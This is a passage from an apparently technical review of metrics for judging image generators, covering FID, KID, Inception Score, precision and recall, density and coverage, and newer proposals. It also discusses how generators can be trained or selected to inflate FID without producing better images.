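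The kernel determines which differences affect the score. A plain dot product would compare only the average feature vectors. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) criticise the KID in *APEX*, arguing that MMD is extremely sensitive to kernel settings. They prefer the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the feature vectors onto many random directions and compares the one-dimensional distributions. Their objection applies less to the KID than to MMD in general, because Bińkowski and colleagues fixed the kernel partly to avoid tuning it. Still, a kernel other than their cubic one could rank two similar generators differently.

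In practice, the KID and the FID usually agree. Bińkowski and colleagues trained eight GANs on photographs of bedrooms, and the table shows five of them. The critic is the GAN's discriminator.

| Images | IS | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, small critic | 2.40 | 292.8 | 0.370 |
| Cramér GAN, small critic | 3.46 | 122.0 | 0.132 |
| Cramér GAN, large critic | 3.44 | 54.2 | 0.050 |
| WGAN-GP, large critic | 3.12 | 41.4 | 0.039 |
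| MMD GAN, large critic | 2.80 | 32.0 | 0.028 |
| Real photographs | 2.36 | 2.5 | 0.000 |

The FID and the KID rank all eight GANs in the same order. The Inception Score ranks the real photographs below all eight, including a GAN with an FID of 293, and is highest for the GAN that the other two metrics rank second-worst. Using the KID instead of the FID rarely changes which generator ranks first, so the KID's main advantage is its behaviour on small samples.

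### Testing the metrics themselves

In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran the broadest early comparison of metrics. They tested the Inception Score, a modified MODE score that does not reduce to the Inception Score, MMD, the FID, the Wasserstein distance calculated directly on samples, and a nearest-neighbour two-sample test.

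The nearest-neighbour test pools equal numbers of real and generated images, then labels each image as real or generated to match its nearest neighbour among the rest. If the two distributions match, accuracy is about 50%. If they are clearly different, accuracy is close to 100%. If the generator has copied every real image in the set, accuracy is 0%, because each image's nearest neighbour is its copy in the other set.

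The researchers used CelebA faces and bedroom photographs, usually 2,000 images per set. They calculated every metric, including the Inception Score, with ResNet-34, another classifier trained on ImageNet. Most experiments used real images altered in a known way, so the correct result was known.

| Test | What the researchers did | Metrics that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real from generated | Replaced a growing share of real images with a GAN's output | IS and MODE on bedrooms; the Wasserstein distance barely moved |
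| Mode collapse | Replaced whole clusters of images with the cluster's centre | None |
| Mode dropping | Removed clusters and filled the gap from the others | IS and MODE |
| Harmless changes | Shifted images by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15° | None |
| Small samples | Reduced the number of images | Wasserstein below 1,000 images; IS at every size on bedrooms |
| Memorisation | Mixed in training images and compared scores against training and held-out sets | IS and MODE |

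In tests by Xu and colleagues, the Inception Score improved as fake bedrooms replaced real ones, and it hardly changed when almost all the clusters were missing. They recommended MMD and the nearest-neighbour test, and found that the FID also performed well. They also found that distance-based metrics need a suitable feature space, because distances between raw pixels failed several of the same tests.

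The Inception Score's failure to detect missing clusters might not carry over to ImageNet, because the tests used faces and bedrooms, which have no ImageNet class. Its failure to detect memorisation would carry over, because the score uses no real images and so can't compare training images with held-out ones. The study is also weaker evidence for the KID than for MMD in general. Inception features gave very similar results to those from ResNet-34, but the researchers did not test the KID's cubic kernel.

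Xu and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour test separately for real and generated images. For typical GANs it was lower on the real ones, a difference that a single accuracy would hide. They attributed this to generated images bunching around the centres of real clusters, so that real images have generated neighbours while the generated images mostly have one another.

### Why one number is not enough

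FID and MMD are symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets leaves them unchanged. A generator that draws only cats when the real data are cats and dogs gets the same distance as one that draws both when the real data are only cats. The first lacks variety, while the second produces images it shouldn't.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on handwritten digits. Both have an FID of 49, but one draws clean examples of only some digits, and the other draws all ten badly. A digit classifier was 96.7% confident on average on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's.

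They also built a controlled version from CIFAR-10, using real images from five classes as the reference and sets of real images from one to ten classes in place of generated images. The set missing one reference class and the set with one extra class had similar FIDs. The Inception Score generally rose as classes were added, even when those classes were not in the reference.

Sajjadi and colleagues borrowed the terms precision and recall from the evaluation of classifiers. Informally, precision is how much of the generator's output belongs to the real data, and recall is how much of the real data the generator can produce. Their formal definition splits both distributions around a common part μ:

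real = β × μ + (1 − β) × (what the generator misses)

generated = α × μ + (1 − α) × (what the generator invents)

A generator has precision α at recall β if such a split exists. If the real data are half cats and half dogs and the generator produces only cats, μ is the distribution of cats, precision is 1 and recall is ½.

There are usually many ways to split the mismatch between real and generated images into lost precision and lost recall, so the result is a curve instead of one precision-recall pair. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, but the generator draws 90% cats and 10% dogs. If we say all its output is valid but it misses many dogs, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56. If we say it covers all the real images but adds surplus cats, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. An intermediate split gives 0.6 for both.

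To estimate the curve, Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the Inception features of real and generated images, sorted them into 20 clusters and compared how many images of each kind fell in each cluster. On small pictures of clothes, variational autoencoders generally had lower precision or higher recall than GANs, which agrees with the common view that these autoencoders produce blurrier and more varied images.

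The same paper connects the curve to the Inception Score. Across many models trained on handwritten digits, precision had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the uncertainty of labels for single images, and recall had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the spread of labels over the batch. The two entropies in the Inception Score are therefore rough stand-ins for precision and recall, which the score merges into one number. The stand-in for recall is rougher because it misses variety within a class. For example, of two GANs that drew only the digit 1, the one that sometimes tilted it had higher recall.

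### Precision and recall with nearest-neighbour balls

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, returned to a simpler definition with one value for each. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the real data's region, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the generator's region. The regions come from nearest neighbours:

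1. Calculate feature vectors for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. They used the VGG-16 classifier.
2. Around each real vector, draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. They used k = 3. Together the balls form the real data's region.
3. Precision is the share of generated vectors that lie in at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated vectors in the same way. Recall is the share of real vectors that lie in at least one of them.

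A handful of points on a line shows how this works. Let the real images be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and let k = 2. The point 4 has its two nearest neighbours at a distance of 2, so its ball runs from 2 to 6. The point 0 has to reach as far as 4, so its ball runs from −4 to 4. All the real balls together cover −4 to 12. Now take two generators, one tightly truncated and one not:

| Generated points | Region of the generated balls | Precision | Recall |
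|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| −5, 1, 4, 7, 13 | −14 to 22 | 3/5 | 5/5 |

The truncated generator produces only typical values, so all of them lie in the real region, but its own region contains just one real point. The other generator's region contains all the real points, but two of its outputs lie outside the real region.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the same pattern in StyleGAN. With maximal truncation, precision was high and recall was zero, and as they loosened it, precision fell and recall rose. The clustering method of Sajjadi and colleagues wrongly showed both rising, probably because truncation packs many generated images into clusters that contain no real ones.

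Precision and recall also showed differences that the FID did not. Two StyleGAN configurations had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken. BigGAN had a good FID on lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, because missing variety raises the FID only slightly for classes that have little variety.

### Outliers, density and coverage

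Each ball must be large enough to reach its central point's neighbours, so an isolated point gets a very large ball. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that this makes precision and recall vulnerable to outliers, and proposed density and coverage as replacements.

Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, whereas precision only checks whether any do. Density is the sum of these counts divided by k times the number of generated images. An image in a crowded part of the real data lies in many balls, while one that lies only in an outlier's ball counts once. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. It uses balls only around real images, which have fewer outliers than generated ones.

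The points on the line show both faults, again with k = 2:

| Real points | Generated points | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 30 | 14, 16, 18, 40, 42 | 5/5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | −12, −10, 18, 20, 22 | 0/5 | 0 | 5/5 | 0/5 |

In the top row, the ball around the real outlier at 30 extends from 6 to 54, so precision is perfect for generated points that are at least 6 away from any real one. In the bottom row, the generated points lie on either side of the real data and their huge balls contain all of it, so recall is perfect even though no generated point is near a real one.

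Naeem and colleagues also worked out the scores a perfect generator should get. Its expected density is 1. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, counting both sets, are all real, and for a perfect generator each neighbour has about an even chance of being real. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for the k = 5 they recommend with 10,000 images. No simple formula gives the corresponding values for precision and recall. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97, while precision and recall were only 0.68 and 0.67.

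In tests on StyleGAN images, adding the oddest generated images raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%. In a test on handwritten digits, coverage fell gradually as zeros came to dominate the set, while recall did not reflect the change until more than 90% of the images were zeros.

Density has no upper limit, which makes high values hard to interpret. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also found it unreliable as the number of samples grows. Coverage works only if the balls are small. In the line example, the truncated generator has a recall of 1/5 but a coverage of 5/5, because all five real balls include the point 4. Samples of 10,000 images are far denser than five points, but researchers now dispute whether their balls are small enough.

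### Criticism of these measures

Measures based on these balls can easily give a poor generator perfect scores. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that outputs only the two training images farthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. The ball around each image reaches the other, so together the balls contain all the training data and recall is 1. In the line example, this generator would output 0 and 8.

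Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that every current metric of fidelity (realism) or diversity (variety) is flawed. They tested six pairs, one metric of each type, on 14 simple artificial cases, such as two Gaussians that drift apart. They set criteria for each case in advance. Some required the metric to move in the right direction, and stricter ones required it to come close to 0 or 1 when it should. Of the 30 checks on each metric, density passed 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9. The other eight metrics passed between 9 and 13.

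No metric detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. All of them depend on straight-line distance, in which the matching dimensions mask the one that differs. Their scores also changed with the size of the data set, in some cases even at 10,000 points. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

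They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic, and they reply that a metric that fails many simple cases is unlikely to work on complicated ones. The second is that some checks are irrelevant or badly designed, and they reply that each metric fails too many checks for this to matter. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, but say that its users need to know how it fails.

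The paper sets out to prove only that the metrics are flawed, and its reply about irrelevant checks is persuasive for that claim. The reply is less persuasive as a guide to how the metrics behave on images. Two of the 14 cases concern tables of data, some criteria demand exact limits that a ranking of generators doesn't need, and none of the cases uses image features. Naeem and colleagues' experiments on faces, bedrooms and digits remain better evidence about images, and in them coverage clearly improved on recall.

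Another criticism is that single values of precision and recall omit proportions. Under the region-based definition, the generator that draws 90% cats and 10% dogs has perfect precision and recall, because both animals appear in both sets. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out that several established measures capture only the extreme ends of the precision-recall curve, and they estimate the whole curve by training classifiers to separate real from generated images.

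Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, measured the effect with real ImageNet photographs. They took 100 of the 1,000 classes and raised their share of the images from 10% to 90%. Recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, while the FID worsened from 0.76 to 26.6. When they instead removed classes completely, recall fell from 0.71 to 0.36 with 100 classes left.

Their broader criticism is that the balls are too large. In a two-dimensional example, the real set is the five corners of a pentagon, and the generated set is the centre plus the corners of a larger, rotated pentagon. With k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all perfect, and the Fréchet distance is zero because the means and covariances match. The KID's kernel would barely distinguish the two sets, since their first three moments nearly agree.

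They then added noise to the compressed form of 5,000 photographs and decoded the results into visibly damaged versions. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, and coverage fell only to 0.99. This is a somewhat unfair test of the balls, because each damaged photograph stays close to its original in the reference set, while a generator's faulty images have no such original. The choice of k is a more general problem. For one recent generator, precision was 0.52 at k = 1, 0.78 at k = 3 and 0.95 at k = 10.

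Vashist and colleagues propose using the Chamfer distance, which replaces the balls with distances between the sets. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. On the line, the truncated generator gets 0.24 for fidelity and 2.08 for coverage, and the wider one gets 2.4 and 0.8. The truncated generator therefore does better on fidelity and the wider one on coverage, as they should. The generator with points on either side of the data, which had perfect recall, gets 11.6 on both.

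They applied it to ImageNet generators, using k = 1 and features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. IMM can generate images in one or a few steps, and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model.

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
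| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.0 | 53.9 |

One-step IMM has higher recall than DiT-XL/2 but is worse on every other measure in the table. Its higher recall could come from the fault that Naeem and colleagues described, in which poor, scattered images inflate the generator's region. StyleGAN-XL is close to DiT-XL/2 on FID but well behind it on both Chamfer measures.

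However, the Chamfer distance doesn't completely separate realism from variety. In the experiment with damaged photographs, the damaged set covered the same scenes as the originals, but Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 31.4 to 35.0, almost exactly as much as Chamfer-Fidelity. If all of a generator's images are poor, every real image is far from its nearest generated one, even if the generated images are varied. Vashist and colleagues also report no human ratings, so they support the new rankings mainly with expectations, such as that more sampling steps should give better images.

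## Flaws that comparison with real images does not remove

The FID and the KID compare generated images with real ones, but they use features from the same ImageNet classifier that supplies the labels for the Inception Score. A difference between the two sets affects the score only if it changes the features in a way that the metric's formula measures.

### Features from an ImageNet classifier

The Inception network computes its class scores from the feature vector in a single linear step. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined which parts of an image affect the FID. They calculated the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and traced how much each of its regions could change the FID. On FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, the influential regions were typically outside the face and matched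 the object the network had predicted, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. On pictures of cats, which ImageNet covers, unlike faces, the influential regions were mostly on the cat.

This suggests that a set of faces could get a good FID by having the right mix of seat belts and bow ties. The researchers tested the idea without changing the generator. They first picked generated images so that the network's top labels occurred as often as in the real photographs, which lowered the FID by 8 to 11% on five data sets. They then tried a stronger version:

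1. Generate 250,000 images with StyleGAN2.
2. Give each image a weight, and adjust the weights until the FID of the weighted set is as low as possible.
3. Draw 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities.

| Data set | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 features | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −4% |
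| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −5% |

The images showed no clear improvement even though the FID fell by 60%, a drop that would look like a breakthrough if a new generator achieved it. The images with the largest and smallest weights included realistic and visibly flawed examples in about equal proportions. The KID fell just as readily, although nobody had optimised it.

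Some of the gain may be legitimate. A generator that draws too few hats does differ from the data, and picking more pictures with hats corrects that. But the last two columns suggest that this part is small. The distance measured with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, also fell a lot, while the distance measured with CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet labels, barely changed.

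A model's FID can also improve by accident, without its images getting better. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2. But its faces had more distortions, and people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's. The Fréchet distance on CLIP features was also better for StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the pretrained network leaked information about ImageNet classes into the generator, which then reproduced the class-related features of the real photographs more closely.

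### Comparing the metrics with human ratings

Those experiments used face, animal and scene collections that ImageNet covers unevenly. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found the same problem on ImageNet itself. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on bedroom photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants judged single images, some generated and some from the training data, as real or fake, giving 207,000 answers. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means that a model's images are harder to distinguish from photographs.

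The researchers compared these rates with 17 metrics. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric calculated from Inception features correlated strongly with human judgment. Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and matched GANs on faces, but GANs often had a better FID. This fits the earlier finding that the FID ranks VQ-VAE-2's near-copies of photographs below BigGAN's output.

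Human error rates measure only realism, while the FID also responds to variety. A model that produced only typical, convincing images should get a high error rate and a poor FID, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that the FID is wrong. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class using the Vendi score, and found that low variety did not explain the diffusion models' poor FIDs. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most of them, although its variety was much further from that of the training data. They also ruled out the possibility that participants were mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes.

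They then replaced the Inception network with eight other networks. The Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance ranked the generative models almost identically when they used the same features, so the choice of network mattered far more than the choice of formula. A newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet had the same problems as Inception. DINOv2, which was trained on a large and varied collection of images, agreed best with human judgments. It also responded to the whole picture, while the classifiers concentrated on one object.

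Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features is a clear improvement for comparing realism across families of models, but it is less convincing as an overall measure of a generator. The researchers chose DINOv2 largely because it agreed with ratings of realism, and they acknowledge that the resulting distance weights realism more than variety. A diffusion model still scored very well when strong guidance made its images of each class much more alike.

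### Distributions with the same mean and covariance

Even with better features, the Fréchet formula gives zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, demonstrated this in two dimensions with a round Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians. They moved the four parts of the mixture steadily apart while keeping its overall mean and covariance fixed. The formula gave zero throughout, while a kernel distance rose from 0 to 245.

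Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard tests of whether the Inception features of 30,000 COCO photographs follow a Gaussian, and all three rejected it with p-values of virtually zero. Betzalel and colleagues had tested random one-dimensional projections of the features and found that CLIP's were much closer to Gaussian than Inception's, with average p-values on ImageNet of 0.09 for CLIP and about 10⁻⁵⁸ for Inception. Jayasumana and colleagues tested the full vectors and rejected a Gaussian for CLIP as well. With tens of thousands of images, though, a test can reject a Gaussian over a departure too small to matter, so the p-values don't measure how much the false assumption affects the Fréchet distance.

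The comparison with human raters is more useful. The researchers took Muse, a text-to-image model that builds a picture in steps, and compared its full version with one they stopped early so that its images would look worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters viewed a pair of images, one from each version, made with the same random seed.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
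| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The FID and the KID both gave a better score to the version that raters rejected. In another test, the researchers randomly replaced about a fifth of the codes from which Muse's images are decoded. This visibly damaged the images but improved the FID from 21.40 to 18.02.

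The Muse comparison covers only one pair of models, and the metrics were computed on different images from the ones the raters judged. The images for the FID were generated from COCO captions, and the raters' images came from another set of prompts. The KID was also wrong, although it doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, so that assumption alone can't explain the error. The Inception features are a more likely cause.

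CMMD, their replacement, changes both parts. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy on CLIP embeddings, multiplied by 1,000 for readability, with the kernel

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ), σ = 10

In principle, this Gaussian kernel detects any difference between two distributions. The KID's cubic kernel could not distinguish Barratt and Sharma's data from the generator that outputs only −1.73 and 1.73, but the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared distance of 0.18 between them.

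However, the width of the kernel matters. Researchers usually scale CLIP embeddings to length 1, which puts any two of them at most 2 apart. If CMMD's embeddings have that length, the exponent never exceeds 0.02 in size, and the kernel is almost exactly 1 − ‖x − y‖²/200. CMMD is then approximately proportional to the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so it would hardly respond to a loss of variety that left the average unchanged. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the width had little effect on the trends they saw, but their tests mostly damaged images or stopped generators early, which tends to move the average.

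### Noise with a better FID than photographs

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited the FID's dependence on two statistics, the mean and covariance of Inception features. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until both statistics approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, while 512 real photographs not used in the optimisation have an FID of 58.6.

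The size of the gap is partly due to the FID's sample bias, which is very large at 512 images. The noise also had an advantage because Chen fitted it to the reference statistics, presumably including their chance errors. In a larger test with CIFAR-10 features, Chen built an artificial set of feature vectors that form two clusters but have the same mean and covariance as the real ones. With 25,000 vectors, its FID was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real features. The safer conclusion is that nonsense can score about as well as real data on the FID.

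The KID has a similar weakness, because it is zero whenever the first three moments match. Chen's KID estimate was −0.0003 for 2,500 two-cluster vectors and 0.0001 for real features, both effectively zero. These sets come from a deliberate search, like the adversarial images that get high Inception Scores, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce them.

Chen's proposed metric, ZID, combines six statistics based on how similar the images are within each set. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and counts how often a shuffle gives as large a score. The noise images scored 17.2, against 0.86 for real photographs, and none of 499 shuffles matched the noise images' score. ZID can also show whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which the FID and KID do not.

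Chen also tested a more ordinary fault, lost variety, by shrinking the spread of real features by a small or a large amount and checking which version each metric scored as worse. With 200 vectors per set, ZID was right in all 100 comparisons, the KID in 64 and the FID in 27. The FID usually gave the better score to the set that had lost more variety, probably because its sample bias penalises varied sets more. However, the FID detected missing classes slightly more often than ZID did. ZID's scores also depend on the sample size, and Chen's evidence for them comes mainly from controlled changes to features, so it gives little indication of how well they match human judgment.

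### Two other metrics proposed in 2026

APEX, by Gallegati and colleagues, applies the sliced Wasserstein distance to CLIP or DINOv2 features. They measured how well each metric's ranking correlated with human ratings, first on photographs that they had damaged by known amounts and then on AGIQA-3K, a collection of images from ten generators.

| Metric | Features | Damaged photographs | Generated images |
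|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | 0.847 | 0.371 |
| KID | Inception | 0.807 | 0.126 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 0.804 | 0.626 |
| APEX | CLIP | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| MMD | DINOv2 | 0.649 | 0.707 |
| APEX | DINOv2 | 0.812 | 0.705 |

In the table, the FID does best on blur, noise and similar damage, the kind of test Heusel and colleagues used to introduce it, but it falls far behind on generated images. The choice of distance makes almost no difference on generated images, where CMMD and APEX perform about the same on CLIP features, as do MMD and APEX on DINOv2 features. This supports Stein and colleagues' conclusion that the network matters most.

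The evidence from generated images is thin, though, because the p-values in the study imply about 20 groups of images. LPIPS, which is designed to compare two versions of the same picture, also scored 0.747 when the researchers compared each generated image with an unrelated photograph. That is higher than any metric in the table, which suggests that the test doesn't separate good metrics from bad ones very well.

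*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) addresses images that are further from ImageNet. It uses features from RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. The researchers tested how well different features separate real brain scans from scans generated by a diffusion model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RadioDINO features scored 0.819, CLIP 0.582 and Inception 0.555. Their distance also responded 1.4 to 1.8 times as strongly to altered tumours as to equally large altered areas of healthy tissue, while a distance on Inception features responded almost equally to both.

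M3-Score reports realism, copying and coverage separately, each from a different layer of the network. The diffusion model's scans were nearly as realistic as real ones but covered only 38% of the real set. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to a set of real scans, evidently by mistake.) When the researchers removed some kinds of image from a generated set, nearest-neighbour recall rose because the balls around the remaining images grew, while coverage fell, as it should.

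Specialised features aren't always better. Nishankar and colleagues cite a study by Woodland and colleagues that covered sixteen generators on four types of medical image and found that ImageNet features agreed with experts better than features from networks trained on medical scans did. In Nishankar and colleagues' own tests, CMMD ranked a set of CT scans, which were the wrong type of image, above the output of a weak MRI generator. The FID ranked the two correctly.

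### Copies of the training images

A generator that reproduced its training images would do extremely well on nearly all of these metrics. Researchers usually calculate the FID and the KID against the training set, so the two sets of images would differ only because of sampling. The Inception Score would also be high, as it is for ImageNet's training photographs.

Using held-out photographs as the reference catches only some generators that copy their training images. It catches one that repeats a few hundred images, because so few can't cover the variety in the data. But a generator that reproduces the whole training set evenly is as close to the held-out photographs as the training photographs are, and no generator could be expected to do better.

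A direct test has to look for copies of training images. Stein and colleagues searched 100,000 images from each of their 41 models using a calibrated pixel distance proposed by Carlini and colleagues. It divides the distance between a generated image and its nearest training image by the typical distance to other similar training images. Without this division, a plain picture, such as a white plate on a white table, could look like a copy because it lies close to many others. They found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Some looser copies, with the same content but different pixels, made up less than 0.5% of the images from the diffusion model DiT-XL/2.

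The researchers then used the CIFAR-10 copies to check three automatic measures. One, AuthPct, counts a generated image as authentic if it is further from its nearest training image than that training image is from its own nearest neighbour. An example with training images at 0, 2 and 6 on a line shows the difficulty.

| Generated image | Nearest training image | Distance to it | That image's distance to its own neighbour | Authentic? |
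|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (a copy) | 2 | 0.01 | 2 | No |
| 1.5 (new and realistic) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| 20 (nothing like the data) | 6 | 14 | 4 | Yes |

The measure rejects the copy, but it also rejects a realistic new image and accepts a very poor one. A better generator can therefore get a worse result without copying anything.

Stein and colleagues found this kind of confusion when they recalculated AuthPct with test images, which the models had never seen, in place of the training images. The results should have changed a great deal if AuthPct measured memorisation, but they hardly changed. The same happened with the C_T score, which compares how close generated and held-out images are to the training set. The third measure, based on a model of the likelihood, correlated poorly with the share of copies. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly and publishing the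 share they make up, although the search takes work and needs tuning for each data set. It also can't detect when a generator pastes together parts of different training images.

### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

For most of its history, the FID influenced generators only through researchers' choices. But the whole formula can be differentiated, so it can also serve as a training objective. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) added the FID to the ordinary training loss of SNGAN, a standard GAN, and lowered its FID from 22 to 11. Some images improved visibly, including one from another GAN, BigGAN, in which the extra training added a missing head.

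The main obstacle to training a generator directly on FID was that a reliable FID needs far more images than a training step can process. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* addresses this by keeping a running average of the mean and covariance of image features over many batches. Each step generates 1,024 images, adds their features to the average, and calculates the distance from it, but adjusts the generator only through the new images. Using the current batch alone worsened one generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while using the running average lowered it to 0.81.

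To find out what this did to the images, the researchers calculated Fréchet distances with six networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Distances from different networks have different scales, so they divided each one by the distance that real validation photographs get from the same network:

ratio = FD(generated, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs)

FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios. Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better. The table shows one generator's results under different training targets. SigLIP, like CLIP, is a network trained on images and captions, and MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

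| Network used as the training target | FID | IS | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 255 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 295 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 399 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 308 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.00 |

The version trained on Inception features had the best FID, half that of real photographs, and its images looked better than the original generator's. The versions trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure, but their FIDs were worse than the original generator's. Choosing among the single-network versions by FID would therefore have meant picking the wrong one.

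The combined target gets the best FDr⁶, partly because three of the six networks in the average are also in the target. But the ratios for the other three also fell by more than half.

Training other generators on Inception alone worsened their scores on the broader measure, FDr⁶. For JiT-B, the FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The researchers had also cut JiT-B from many sampling steps to one, which could account for some of the loss. In a stress test, they optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times larger than usual. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, better than where it began, but FDr⁶ rose to 50.66 and the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts.

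*AdvFD* calls this behaviour Fréchet hacking and shows it developing during training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, one generator's distance on Inception features improved by 29.4% while its distance on CLIP features worsened by 8.5%. The researchers also froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern left visible marks on every image but improved the FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

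Their remedy adds a network that keeps learning during training. It searches for features on which real and generated images differ, and the generator then reduces the difference, much as in a GAN. The method rescales these features to the spread of the real images so that the network cannot increase the distance by making all its features larger. Compared with training on fixed networks alone, this lowered FDr⁶ by 38% for one generator and 32% for a larger one. The generators still learn to match a set of networks, though, so ratings from people remain the better check.

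*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) uses this technique to fine-tune generators that produce medical scans matching a given anatomical outline. If a generator learns to match a network's features, evaluating it on the same features reveals little about whether the anatomy is right.

### Is the FID still the better guide?

A defender of the FID can accept these flaws and still prefer it to the Inception Score. They can argue that the Inception Score fails in routine use, whenever a generator loses variety within a class or researchers apply it to faces, while the FID goes badly wrong only in unusual circumstances. There is good evidence for this. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider the FID highly dependable for following a training run, and say that FID improvements from tuning a model's settings generally correspond to better images. They base the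 second claim on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, which is informal evidence but not negligible.

Betzalel and colleagues' results on synthetic data support the same conclusion. In their ranking test, described earlier, the FID agreed with the KL divergence more closely than the Inception Score did, and related metrics agreed even more closely.

| Metric | Agreement with the KL ranking (Kendall's τ) | Pairs in the same order |
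|---|---|---|
| FID extrapolated to unlimited images | 0.81 | 90% |
| FID with better resizing | 0.79 | 90% |
| KID | 0.78 | 89% |
| FID | 0.70 | 85% |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 79% |
| Inception Score extrapolated to unlimited images | 0.47 | 73% |

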